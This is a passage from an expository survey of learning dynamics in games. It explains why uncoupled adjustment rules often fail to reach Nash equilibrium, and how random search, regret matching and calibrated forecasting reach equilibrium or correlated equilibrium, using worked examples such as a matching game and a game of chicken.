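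Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the underlying problem in such examples is the lack of information, rather than best responses or the habit of moving towards better payoffs, because their theorem also covers rules that nobody would call rational. But fictitious play isn't smooth, because a best response can jump from one move to another when a forecast changes slightly, and this can help. In the matching game, the frequencies under fictitious play approach the equilibrium even if both players' payoffs are private.

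### Families of games in which adjustment works

Hart and Mas-Colell list several kinds of games in which some uncoupled rules are guaranteed to converge, including two-player zero-sum games. They point out that knowing a game belongs to such a family can reveal other players' payoffs. If the matching game were zero-sum, B would lose a whenever both players showed Heads, so B could infer a from its own payoffs and move straight to 1/(1 + a). The rule that seemed to require knowledge of everyone's payoffs would then be uncoupled.

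In a potential game, a single function of everybody's strategies rises or falls by exactly what a player gains or loses by changing strategy alone. The simplest case is a game in which all the players have the same payoffs, like two friends who want to meet. If the players change their choices one at a time, and only when they gain by it, each change raises the function. With finitely many combinations of choices, the changes must end, and they end only when nobody can gain by changing alone. The players don't need to know that the function exists.

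Dominance-solvable games are those in which repeatedly deleting bad strategies leaves only one for each player. In Bernheim's account of reasoning, Row had to know Column's payoffs to rule out C4. A Row who plays repeatedly can simply notice that Column has stopped using C4, and then drop R4. (Bernheim's own game isn't dominance-solvable, because the deletions leave three strategies for each player.)

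Fictitious play makes the frequencies converge in all of these families, even if the players don't know that their game belongs to one. It is enough that the players' payoffs fit together in the right way, and that fit rules out the combinations that made Ben's equilibrium probability independent of his own payoffs.

### How often best responses cycle

Whether this is reassuring depends on how many games belong to such families. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, drew the payoffs of two-player games at random and had the players take turns choosing the best response to each other's last move. This process ends either at an equilibrium in pure strategies or in a cycle like Shapley's. When each player had 30 moves and the two players' payoffs were unrelated, 84 per cent of the games contained at least one cycle and 36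 per cent had no pure equilibrium. With 10 moves and strongly opposed payoffs (a correlation of −0.7), 97.3 per cent of the games contained at least one cycle.

Pangallo and colleagues then simulated six learning rules in 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player, starting each game from 100 different points. The relative size of the cycles predicted how often each rule failed to converge, with a weighted R-squared above 0.75 for every rule. Five of the rules don't use the opponent's payoffs. The sixth does, because each player predicts the opponent's next move and responds to it. It also failed more often in games where cycles made up a larger share, so knowing the payoffs isn't enough to ensure convergence if players use them only to predict the next move.

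These figures overstate the problem for mixed equilibria. Alternating best responses can only stop at a pure equilibrium, whereas fictitious play often reached a mixed one, so it failed less often than the cycles suggested. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, counted cycles exactly. Large zero-sum games have about as many cycles of each length as large games with unrelated payoffs, although under fictitious play the frequencies of play converge in every zero-sum game. But random zero-sum games rarely have pure equilibria. If each player has ten moves, a random game with identical payoffs has more than five pure equilibria on average and one with unrelated payoffs has one, while a random zero-sum game has only about one chance in nine thousand of having any.

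It is also unclear how much a random table of payoffs resembles a real auction or a price war. Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach to that of Robert May, who showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Ecologists then had to explain why real ones persist. If people do reach equilibrium in complicated competitive games, theorists would likewise need to find out what makes those games unusual.

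### Rules that may use everyone's payoffs

In some games, even rules that use all the payoffs can fail to converge to equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) presents a game with three moves per player in which no continuous, deterministic rule for moving players from their current strategies to their next ones converges to equilibrium, at least under a demanding definition of convergence.

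The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the possible pairs of mixed strategies form a solid shape without holes. A rule that drew every starting point into the loop, and came to rest only there, would in effect shrink a solid disc onto its rim, which no continuous motion can do. So some starting points never lead to equilibrium. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the result also holds for ε-approximate equilibria with ε up to about 0.09. For small ε, it remains true when all the payoffs change slightly.

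Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, explain that the theorem depends on a strict definition of convergence, which treats all the equilibria on the loop alike. A rule that moves players straight toward one chosen equilibrium from any starting point reaches equilibrium in every game. In the game with the loop, such a rule moves players away from other equilibria, which the strict definition forbids. Almost all games have no such loop.

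So one rule works if the players know all the payoffs, but it is hard to carry out. Biggar and colleagues give a fast method for finding any equilibrium that lies on a given line. Anyone who could quickly compute the direction in which the rule moves would have such a line, and so could find an equilibrium quickly. No known method finds equilibria quickly for all games, and computer scientists have strong evidence that none exists. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that reaches equilibrium in all games has the same problem, however many steps it is allowed. They have proved this for two families of rules.

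This obstacle differs from Hart and Mas-Colell's. The game with Ann, Ben and Cara has no loop, and anyone who knew the three private amounts could easily compute the equilibrium. The rule that moves directly toward the equilibrium fails in this game only because nobody knows all three amounts.

### Rules that keep a record

Hart and Mas-Colell acknowledged that their players respond only to the present state of play, so remembering past play might help. Uncoupled rules that combine memory with random experiments can keep play near equilibrium most of the time. Other uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion in which the players' choices may depend on each other.

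A smooth rule without randomness can reach equilibrium in more games if each player also keeps a running record of each action's payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules higher-order. A player can use the record to extrapolate, responding to the direction of payoffs as well as their current level. The argument about the trace no longer applies, because the record adds rows and columns to the Jacobian matrix, and a record that fades over time adds a negative number to the diagonal. In a simulation of Jordan's game, the three players converged even though only one of them extrapolated. Toonsi and Shamma proved that, for a wide class of games, if an isolated equilibrium gives every action positive probability, then some higher-order uncoupled rule leads to it from nearby points. The same rule also works in slightly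 different games.

But no single rule works for all payoffs. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each respond to what the next person's probability will be one unit of time ahead if it keeps changing at its current speed. They converge when all three private amounts are 1. If we divide all of Ann's payoffs by ten, she reacts ten times more slowly and they spiral away from equilibrium again. Yet by Nash's standard, this is still the same game with the same equilibrium. Toonsi and Shamma prove that every linear rule of their kind fails in this way for some rescaling of one player's payoffs. Their first theorem also doesn't show how to choose a rule that works, so players who don't know the payoffs still don't know which rule to use.

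Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extended the positive result to finite games in general, and to players who see only the payoff they receive in each round. They also constructed pairs of games for which no single rule can reach the mixed equilibrium of both.

Some equilibria require rules that no sensible person would follow. When two friends want to meet at one of two places, one equilibrium has both choosing at random. A higher-order rule can reach it, but only if its internal record is unstable. Someone following the rule may then fail to settle on the better action even when the payoffs stop changing. Toonsi and Shamma propose excluding such rules. This seems reasonable, and little is lost here because the friends have two better equilibria.

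### Quantum players

In a November 2026 paper, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong ask whether the same limits hold when strategies are quantum states. They first replace each coin in Jordan's game with a qubit, its quantum counterpart. The trace is again zero, and no smooth uncoupled rule works, even if each player has a complete description of the others' states.

Quantum mechanics adds a further obstacle when players receive physical copies of each other's states instead of descriptions. In one set of games, Bob has a single best state, whatever Alice does, and Alice's best response is a kind of mirror image of it, called the transpose. Alice can't simply look at Bob's move and respond to it, as she would in an ordinary game, because no physical device can turn an unknown quantum state into its transpose. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong construct four such games that differ only in Bob's payoffs.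 They prove that if a rule without memory lets Alice rest at the equilibrium of all four, it never moves her from her starting point. Ben was stuck for a similar reason, because he had to be able to rest at the equilibrium of every game he couldn't tell apart from his own.

Alice can converge with a little memory if she knows that Bob's best state is on a finite list. She tests each new copy against her current guess and changes the guess when a test fails. A wrong guess eventually fails a test, and a correct one never does. For the four games, she needs only two bits of memory. If Bob's best state can be any pure state of a qubit, no finite memory is enough for Alice to converge in every case. Similarly, B in the halving example could learn a from a list of 1,024 values but could never determine it exactly if it could be anywhere in an interval.

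## The view that random search reaches equilibrium without knowledge of payoffs

Alice could find Bob's state by testing a guess and replacing it whenever a test failed. The same method works even when both players are guessing and changing their strategies. Players try strategies more or less at random and keep those they see no reason to change. Theorists have proved that such uncoupled rules bring players close to equilibrium in every finite game, including Jordan's game with Ann, Ben and Cara, where every smooth uncoupled rule fails.

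### Testing a hypothesis about the opponent

Foster and Young (2003), in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, proposed the first such rule as a way around their own impossibility theorem. Young gives a simple version with a sample size s, say 1,000 plays, and a small tolerance τ. Each player goes through four steps:

1. Pick at random a hypothesis about how often the opponent plays each action.
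2. Play a smoothed best response to it, which means only nearly maximising.
3. In each period, start a test with probability 1/s.
4. During a test, count the opponent's next s actions. If the frequencies differ from the hypothesis by more than τ, return to step 1. Otherwise return to step 2.

In the matching game with a = 3, suppose A's hypothesis is that B shows Heads 60 per cent of the time, and B's is that A does so 20 per cent of the time. Heads looks much better to both, so both show it almost every time. Each then sees the other show Heads in all 1,000 plays of the test, and both drop their hypotheses.

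If both use the smoothed response described earlier for nearly maximising players, their hypotheses can last only if A expects Heads from B about 25 per cent of the time and B expects Heads from A about 53 per cent of the time. Both are then right. B leans towards Tails because A leans slightly towards Heads, and if a were 1, A wouldn't lean at all. So by observing A's behaviour, B learns as much about A's preferences as B needs.

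For any game and any ε > 0, if s is large enough and τ small enough, the players are in an ε-equilibrium in at least 1 − ε of all periods. They never settle permanently, because a correct hypothesis will occasionally fail a test by chance. If they raise s and lower τ slowly enough, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria, meaning that the chance that they are more than any given distance from equilibrium shrinks to zero. In the original version, the hypotheses are about whole strategies for the repeated game, and the players reach an ε-equilibrium of that game.

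### Regret testing in the matching game

Players can also do without hypotheses. In *Regret testing*, Foster and Young (2006) describe a player with a hat full of tickets, each with an action written on it. In every period the player draws a ticket, takes that action and puts the ticket back. Occasionally a phone call distracts the player, who then picks an action uniformly at random instead. After every s periods, the player compares the average payoff from drawing tickets with the average payoff from each action taken during phone calls. If some action did better than the tickets by more than a tolerance τ, the player takes another hat at random from a shelf that holds every possible mixture of tickets. Otherwise the player keeps the same hat.

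Suppose that A and B play the matching game with a = 3 and hats of 20 tickets. A day has 100,000 plays, the phone rings on one play in 50, and the tolerance is 0.2. Three days might go as follows.

| Day | Heads tickets: A's hat, B's hat | A's average from hat, Heads, Tails | B's average from hat, Heads, Tails | Who takes a new hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10 | 1.00, 1.46, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.52 | A |
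| 2 | 15, 10 | 1.25, 1.52, 0.48 | 0.50, 0.26, 0.75 | both |
| 3 | 10, 5 | 0.75, 0.79, 0.73 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 | neither |

On day 1, A earned 0.46 more from Heads on the phone than from the hat, so A took a new hat. B was satisfied and kept the same one. With A's new hat in use, both players were dissatisfied at the end of day 2 and drew again. The hats they drew for day 3 give the equilibrium probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. This was lucky, because with 21 hats each the chance of drawing exactly that pair is 1 in 441, although the tolerance would also have let the players stop at pairs close to it.

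B never used a, and neither player looked at the other's coin. They could have followed the procedure without knowing they had an opponent. Foster and Young call such rules radically uncoupled, and other theorists call them completely uncoupled.

The players also don't know that they have reached equilibrium. On any later day, there is a chance of a few in a million that A's phone calls will go so unusually well that A gives up a good hat. Foster and Young's proof therefore compares how fast players find a stable pair of hats with how fast they leave it. Suppose players at any other pair reach the stable one within two days with probability at least ρ, and players at the stable pair leave it on any given day with probability at most θ. Then in the long run they spend at most a share 2θ/ρ of their days at any one of the other pairs. Making the day longer shrinks θ exponentially without lowering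 the bound on ρ, so the total share of time away from equilibrium can be made as small as one likes.

The harder part of the proof is to show that ρ is not too small when only one player is dissatisfied. If A moved to a best response each time and B then did the same, they could keep changing hats forever. Because A draws at random, A may draw a hat that makes B dissatisfied too, as on day 2, and then both draw at once and can reach equilibrium.

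That step can take too long if one player has a strategy that is almost as good as any other whatever the opponent does, because this player may hardly ever become dissatisfied. Foster and Young's theorem therefore requires the tolerance to be small relative to a quantity that depends on both players' payoffs. A player who doesn't know the opponent's payoffs can't check this. Foster and Young therefore have the players tighten the tolerance and the other parameters very slowly, so that the parameters eventually suit whatever game they are in. Behaviour then converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in every finite two-person game. Each player needs to keep only seven running numbers in the matching game, though both must tighten their parameters at the same times.

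In *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, Germano and Lugosi extended the result to almost all games with any number of players. In their variant, players occasionally change strategy even when they are satisfied. If the tightening is slow and the search stays local, the players' mixed strategies converge with probability one to a single Nash equilibrium, though chance determines which one. Here too, all players must use the same parameters and begin and end their days together. The guaranteed convergence is also very slow. For ε = 0.1 in the matching game, Foster and Young's formula gives days of more than 10¹⁷ plays, though shorter days may well be enough.

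### How much the players have to remember

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, asked what uncoupled players must remember for a search to reach equilibrium. They started with pure equilibria and players who see each other's actions but remember only the last round. An obvious rule for such players is to repeat their last action if it was a best response to what the others did, and otherwise to choose at random. Players who follow this rule reach equilibrium in any two-player game that has a pure equilibrium and in which best responses are always unique.

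Random search fails in a version of matching pennies with a third option, Pass. If both players pass, each gets 1. If only one passes, the passer gets 0 and the other gets 1. The only pure equilibrium is for both to pass, but in every round at least one player is playing a best response. That player has to stay put because, for all they know, the other's payoffs make the current position the only equilibrium. So the players never switch at the same time, and when one passes, the other has no reason to follow. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that every uncoupled rule with one round of recall has this problem, whether or not it is random.

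Two rounds of recall solve the problem. Players repeat their action only if no one changed their action between the two rounds and their own was a best response. Otherwise they choose at random, even if they were already best-responding. A repeated outcome now signals that everyone may be content, and anyone who isn't can change their action and make everyone choose at random again. If the game has a pure equilibrium, then from any position there is some chance that the players reach one and repeat it within three rounds, so they eventually do and stay there.

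*Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2014) shows when one round of memory is enough for players who choose at random. It is enough in all two-player games where one player has only two actions, and in no larger class defined by the numbers of players and actions alone. The paper also gives a rule without randomness that reaches a pure equilibrium whenever one exists, using three rounds of memory. So players can reach pure equilibria without randomness, though in general they need to remember more than one round.

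Mixed equilibria are harder to reach. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players with long enough but bounded recall can make their long-run frequencies of play match an approximate equilibrium. But no uncoupled rule with bounded recall that ignores the date makes the players' probabilities in each round converge to an approximate equilibrium in every game.

The matching game shows why. Suppose A remembers only the last ten rounds, and both players showed Heads in all of them. If they are playing the equilibrium for a = 3, this happens by chance about once in a billion rounds, and A must still show Heads about half the time afterward. If B instead prefers Heads whatever A does, the only equilibrium is for both to show Heads, so after the same ten rounds A must show Heads nearly every time. A has the same payoffs and memory in both cases, so A must play the same way in both and can't meet both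 requirements.

Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, distinguishes finite recall, which covers only the latest rounds, from finite memory, which has a fixed size but lets a player choose what to remember, including something that happened long ago. Hart and Mas-Colell use finite memory in a rule under which the probabilities of play converge to an approximate equilibrium in every game.

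Suppose two players watch for repeated blocks of four rounds. At first both choose at random, and eventually they happen to play the same block twice in a row. Each treats the frequencies in the block as mixed strategies and checks whether their own is close enough to a best response to the other's. In the next round, a satisfied player repeats their first action from the block, and a dissatisfied one chooses a different action. If both repeat, each knows that the other is satisfied. They then stop updating their records and randomise with the frequencies in the block.

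With a = 3, a block in which A shows Heads twice and B once passes this check. If B had shown Heads twice, A would have objected, unless A had shown Heads all four times, in which case B would have objected. B ends up showing Heads 1/4 of the time without computing that frequency, because A would not let B settle on any other. Regret testing also relies on memory, since a player's current hat records a past draw that nobody could work out from the latest plays.

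This explains why successful search doesn't contradict the theorem about smooth rules. In that theorem, Ben could respond only to the current strategies, so he had to rest wherever he might be in equilibrium. Under the search rules, a satisfied player rests only while the record looks like agreement, and may jump from the same position if the record looks different. The argument about the trace doesn't apply either, because players who jump at random don't have to approach an equilibrium gradually. The goal is often easier too, since many search rules reach only an approximate equilibrium, or stay near one only most of the time.

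### Trial and error with nothing but one's own payoffs

Regret testing requires players to average their payoffs over many rounds. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young 2008) describes a rule that requires no statistics, for people such as commuters, who know how long their own trip took but not who else was on the road. Each player has a usual action, an expected payoff, and one of four moods.

A content player keeps to the usual action apart from rare experiments, and adopts a new action only if it pays more. If the payoff changes when the player wasn't experimenting, someone else must have changed action. The player becomes hopeful if the payoff rose and watchful if it fell, and waits another round. If the payoff is still up, the player becomes content again and expects the higher payoff from then on. If it is still down, the player becomes discontent and tries actions at random, eventually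 becoming content with one of them.

Suppose two friends each earn 1 if they go to the same café and nothing otherwise. If they are content at different cafés, one experiment brings them together. The friend who tries the other café gains and stays, and the other becomes hopeful and then content. If they already meet, one experiment has no lasting effect. The friend who strays earns nothing and returns, while the other is watchful for a round and then content again. They part for longer only if there are two experiments in close succession. If each friend experiments once in a hundred rounds, one of them experiments about once in fifty rounds, but a second experiment soon after the first is much rarer.

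Young proved that players who experiment rarely enough play a pure equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − ε of all periods, provided that the game has one and that any group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it. Nearly all games with a pure equilibrium meet the second condition. The result doesn't cover the matching game, which has no pure equilibrium.

Players can't do much better with so little information. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no rule based only on a player's own actions and payoffs is certain to converge to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. An earlier version of the paper (2010) showed that with finite memory even the share of time spent at pure equilibria can't always approach 1. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that convergence is difficult because players who can't see what others do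 must keep experimenting, even when they seem to be in equilibrium, to notice when a different action has become better. Some rules based on the same information do converge almost surely to an ε-equilibrium, which allows experiments that are rare enough to lower a player's payoff by less than ε.

### Whether search counts as learning

Hypothesis testers learn in the ordinary sense, because most of the time they predict each other well and respond almost optimally. Regret testers make no predictions, but Young suggests that one might still say they learn if their behaviour comes into equilibrium "more or less by accident".

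The players reach equilibrium by accident, but they stay there because neither sees a way to do noticeably better. Random search thus supplies the process missing from Nash's mass-action account, and it works for two individuals who don't know each other's preferences.

But the players make almost no use of what they experience. Foster and Young allow them to favour actions that have recently paid well, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it. It requires only that a dissatisfied player might choose any strategy, including a terrible one. Hart and Mas-Colell note that even a ban on choosing the currently worst action would prevent convergence in some games. In Jordan's game each person has only two actions, so under such a ban Ann, Ben and Cara would always play best responses and keep switching without settling. Hart and Mas-Colell regard "exhaustive experimentation" as a key ingredient of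 success, so these rules are closer to trying every option than to working out which one is right. Foster and Young say that regret testing is a contribution to learning theory and not a literal description of behaviour.

The theorems on random search refute the idea that hidden preferences make equilibrium unreachable, but they justify expecting it only among people who search in roughly the way they describe. Everyone also has to use a compatible rule, with the same block length or the same days, and the theorems don't explain why strangers would share one or want to follow it. Hart and Mas-Colell note that if rules could depend on the date, players could even use the first rounds to communicate their payoffs in code. The rules would still count as uncoupled, but the players would no longer be ignorant of each other's preferences.

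Search may also find an equilibrium that sensible people would avoid. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules, players are more likely to stop at an equilibrium the more mixed it is, because more of the possible blocks of play produce its frequencies. With blocks of ten rounds, there are 63,504 ways for each of the two friends to visit each café five times, and only one way for both to go to the first café every time. So they are much more likely to settle into choosing at random, and to miss each other half the time, than to agree on a café.

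*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) changes hypothesis testing so that it selects better equilibria. Players sometimes replace a hypothesis that has passed its test, and they do this more often when their expected payoff is low. An equilibrium that leaves someone badly off therefore breaks up sooner than one that suits everybody. If these replacements are rare enough, the players spend most of their time at the approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player the most. For example, if meeting at one café is worth 2 to each friend and meeting at the other is worth 1, they mostly meet at the first.

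When players' interests differ, satisfaction depends on how readily each player's payoff leads them to explore. Yang and Wu show that the process can favour a player who is consistently harder to satisfy than the others. Since payoffs can't be compared between players, predicting which equilibrium will last requires knowing how readily each player explores, as well as what each wants.

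## The view that learning supports only weaker predictions than Nash equilibrium

Players who search at random reach Nash equilibrium because they are willing to try almost anything. Much simpler uncoupled rules, with no exhaustive search, also let a theorist predict how often each combination of actions occurs in the long run, even though no player knows the others' preferences. These predictions are usually less precise than those of Nash equilibrium.

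### Equilibrium with a traffic light

Every morning Dana and Eli drive up to opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and each either waits or goes. Game theorists call this game chicken. Dana's payoff is listed first.

| | Eli waits | Eli goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dana waits | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Dana goes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 2.5.

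Now suppose a traffic light shows each driver a signal that the other can't see. On 40 per cent of mornings only Dana gets green, on 40 per cent only Eli does, and on the other 20 per cent both get red. A driver with green knows that the other has red, and goes. A driver with red thinks it two-thirds likely that the other has green, so waiting has an expected payoff of 2 and going about 1.67. Both therefore obey the light, and each expects 3.2, or 6.4 together. No mixture of the Nash equilibria gives the pair more than 6.

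The light creates a correlated equilibrium, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. It is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player would deviate after learning only the action assigned to them. In symbols, a distribution ψ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of actions j and k,

Σ ψ(s) [uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the joint actions s in which i plays j, s₋ᵢ is what the others do in s, and uᵢ is i's payoff function. The left side is what i would gain by playing k whenever told to play j. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

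The drivers meet the condition if each outcome in which exactly one of them goes happens at least as often as both waiting and at least as often as both going. This condition comes from inequalities that each contain only one driver's payoffs, so Dana can make sure that the ones with her payoffs hold without knowing Eli's. An analyst can also use the inequalities to infer something about a player's preferences. Nash equilibrium also requires the two choices to be independent, which neither driver can ensure alone.

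Young uses the term "coarse correlated equilibrium" for a looser notion, which requires only that no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action while the others follow the distribution. When each player has only two actions, as here, it is the same as a correlated equilibrium.

### Regret matching

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, describes players who usually repeat their last action. Before each round, a player works out what each alternative would have earned in all the past rounds in which they took that action. If an alternative would have earned more, the player's regret is the total gain divided by the number of rounds played so far. The player switches to that alternative with a probability proportional to the regret.

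Suppose a is 3 in the matching game and A looks back on 20 rounds. A showed Heads in ten of them, and in those rounds B showed Heads twice and Tails eight times. A showed Tails in the other ten, and B showed each side five times. If A's last move was Heads, A compares the 6 earned in the Heads rounds with the 8 that Tails would have earned, so the regret is 2/20, or 0.1. If A's last move was Tails, A compares the 5 earned in the Tails rounds with the 15 that Heads would have earned, so the regret is 10/20, or 0.5. If the probability of switching is a tenth of the regret, A switches with probability 0.01 after Heads and 0.05 after Tails.

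This rule is uncoupled, because A uses only A's own payoffs and the record of play. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that in any finite game, if everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The regret for playing j instead of k is the left side of the inequality above, with the observed frequencies in place of ψ. So the frequencies are close to a correlated equilibrium whenever everyone's regrets are small, and the rule shrinks regrets by moving players away from actions they regret. The proof builds on a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell about steering several averages at once into a target region, here the region where no regret is positive.

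Players need some inertia for this to work. Two friends who start at different cafés and always switch when they have any regret would swap places every day and never meet. If each sometimes stays put instead, they eventually meet and then have no reason to move.

Players don't even need to know their own payoff functions. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, describes a variant called modified regret matching, in which players know only their available actions and the payoffs they have received. They estimate what another action would have earned them from the rounds in which they chose it.

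In the matching game, this weaker prediction is as precise as Nash equilibrium. Let HT be the share of rounds in which A shows Heads and B shows Tails, and define HH, TH and TT similarly. With a = 3, A has no regrets if 3HH ≥ HT and TT ≥ 3TH. B has none if TH ≥ HH and HT ≥ TT. Together these give

3HH ≥ HT ≥ TT ≥ 3TH ≥ 3HH,

so all five quantities are equal. HH and TH must each be 1/8, and HT and TT must each be 3/8. B therefore shows Heads a quarter of the time in the long run, without ever learning a. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, point out that this holds in every game with two players and two actions each in which all the equilibria are fully mixed. Such a game has one Nash equilibrium, which is also its only correlated equilibrium.

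In Jordan's three-player game, the prediction is weaker. Suppose all three private amounts are 1, and Ann, Ben and Cara are equally likely to produce each of the six outcomes in which they don't all show the same side. When Ann shows Heads, Ben shows Tails two times out of three, so Heads is her best choice. The same reasoning applies to Tails and to the other two players. This is a correlated equilibrium in which each player earns 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 in the only Nash equilibrium. Players who only avoid regret therefore have no reason to prefer the Nash equilibrium.

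### Forecasts that are right on average

In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) prove that if two players make calibrated forecasts of each other's actions and always play a best response to them, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent, and likewise for every other percentage.

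With a = 3, A shows Heads only when A forecasts at least a 25 per cent chance that B will show Heads. Among the rounds in which A showed Heads, B showed Heads 30 per cent of the time when the forecast was 30 per cent, and the other forecasts were equally accurate. So B showed Heads at least 25 per cent of the time across these rounds, and A has no reason to regret showing Heads. The same argument applies to Tails. This procedure is uncoupled too, because A needs only the record and A's own payoffs.

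Calibration is a much weaker requirement than learning to predict. In the halving example, B's forecast of an even split was wrong in every round, but B was calibrated because A showed each side half the time.

A player must randomise their forecasts to be calibrated against every opponent, because an opponent who knows a deterministic forecasting rule can always take the action that the rule gives a lower probability. Foster and Vohra constructed a randomised rule that stays calibrated whatever the opponent does, so each player can be calibrated without the other's help.

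The result also depends on how players break ties. In matching pennies, suppose both players always forecast an even split, and both show Heads in even-numbered rounds and Tails in odd ones. Their forecasts are calibrated, but A wins every round, so their play isn't a correlated equilibrium. Foster and Vohra therefore assume that players break a given tie the same way every time.

Calibrated forecasts can't justify a prediction much narrower than the set of correlated equilibria. Foster and Vohra show that in almost every game, each correlated equilibrium can result from some calibrated rules. Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule isn't enough either. Players who do so always expect to be calibrated, but they may be wrong. For example, A was nearly certain that B showed Heads a quarter of the time, but B showed Tails in every round.

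### Averages that settle while the players do not

The theorems on regret and calibration concern frequencies over the whole history, so they don't imply that play in any particular round is close to equilibrium. Under regret matching, players become less likely to switch as their regrets shrink, so in the matching game A and B each show the same side for longer and longer runs. The overall frequencies approach equilibrium, but if B knew A's rule, B could win almost every round by showing the opposite of A's last move.

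Muthukumar and colleagues prove that some better rules don't avoid this. If both players use these rules in a game like the matching game, their probabilities can't converge to the equilibrium. The rules keep a player's total regret from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, which is the best possible rate. They set the player's probabilities using only how often the opponent has chosen each action so far, and in any given round the probabilities move in a single direction as that frequency rises.

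The trouble arises even if B has already reached equilibrium and shows Heads with probability 1/4. After 10,000 rounds, B's share of Heads will typically differ from 1/4 by about 0.4 percentage points through chance alone. A can't ignore gaps several times that size, because if B's true probability were that far from 1/4, ignoring the gap would make A's regret grow too fast. Chance keeps producing such gaps, so A must keep responding to them.

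Versions of these rules that put extra weight on recent rounds can converge if players see each other's actual probabilities, which Muthukumar and colleagues call a telepathic setting, but not if they see only each other's actions. The proof assumes that the probabilities move in one direction. Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that this assumption is unnecessary and have partial evidence for the conjecture.

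When average play settles, it is close to what Nash described in his mass-action account, but it falls short of his first account, as play did in the halving example.

### Where the coordination comes from

Hart and Mas-Colell find it striking that uncoupled rules can guarantee correlated equilibrium, which presupposes coordinated behaviour, but not Nash equilibrium, which doesn't. They loosely describe this as a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must be present in either the equilibrium concept or the adjustment process.

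The search rules that reach Nash equilibrium fit this pattern, because they require players to use the same block length or the same days. Regret matchers need no such arrangement. The history they all observe acts like the drivers' traffic light, and Hart and Mas-Colell think it reasonable to expect that players who respond to the same history won't act independently.

They also give a geometric reason. Correlated equilibria form a convex set with flat sides, so any average of two correlated equilibria is also one. Nash equilibria are the fixed points of a more complicated map and may be scattered. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) presents correlated equilibria as a relaxation of Nash equilibrium that computers can find quickly.

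### False beliefs that nobody tests

Regret matchers know, or can estimate, what their other actions would have earned, but people often learn only about the options they choose. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium for such cases. Each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about how the others play. These beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play, but they may be wrong about what would happen in situations that play never reaches.

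Rosa, who kept her prices high because she wrongly feared that Tom would retaliate, was in this position. Her mistake had no visible effect, since the two behaved as they would have in a Nash equilibrium. In other cases, such a mistake can have a visible effect. Suppose a café owner can order bread from a new baker or do without. Fresh bread is worth 2 to the owner, stale bread costs 1, and not ordering is worth 0. The baker always prefers to send fresh bread. But if the owner believes that the bread would be stale with probability above 2/3, the owner never orders and so never finds out that ordering would be better. *Learning to play Bayesian games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) uses the same payoffs for a player called Timid.

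The problem arises partly because the owner doesn't know the baker's preferences. An owner who knew them, and knew that the baker was rational, could deduce that the bread would be fresh. An owner who occasionally ordered by accident, much as players using regret testing sometimes act at random, would also find this out.

### What players must be able to observe

Dekel and colleagues ask when such mistakes can persist if players also don't know each other's types. They assume that learning has already settled into a self-confirming equilibrium, rather than modeling the learning itself, and work out which of these equilibria are possible given what the players see after each round.

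The matching game is an easy case. Chance draws a once, A and B know their own payoffs, and each sees the other's coin. If play comes to rest, both players must be right about how often the other shows Heads. The resting points are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria of the game drawn, and B never needs to know a. But this result doesn't show that play will come to rest, and Foster and Young's theorem and the theorem on smooth uncoupled rules both concern players who never do.

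When chance draws new types in every round, players must also learn, at least indirectly, how likely the types are. If they see everyone's types afterwards, their beliefs about those probabilities must be correct. If they see nothing, they may go on playing any strategy that isn't dominated. Dekel and colleagues find two cases between these extremes in which the resting points are the same as the Nash equilibria for the true probabilities. In one, players see each other's actions, and each player's payoff depends only on their own type and on everyone's actions. In the other, players see their own payoffs, and no two combinations of actions and types give a player the same payoff.

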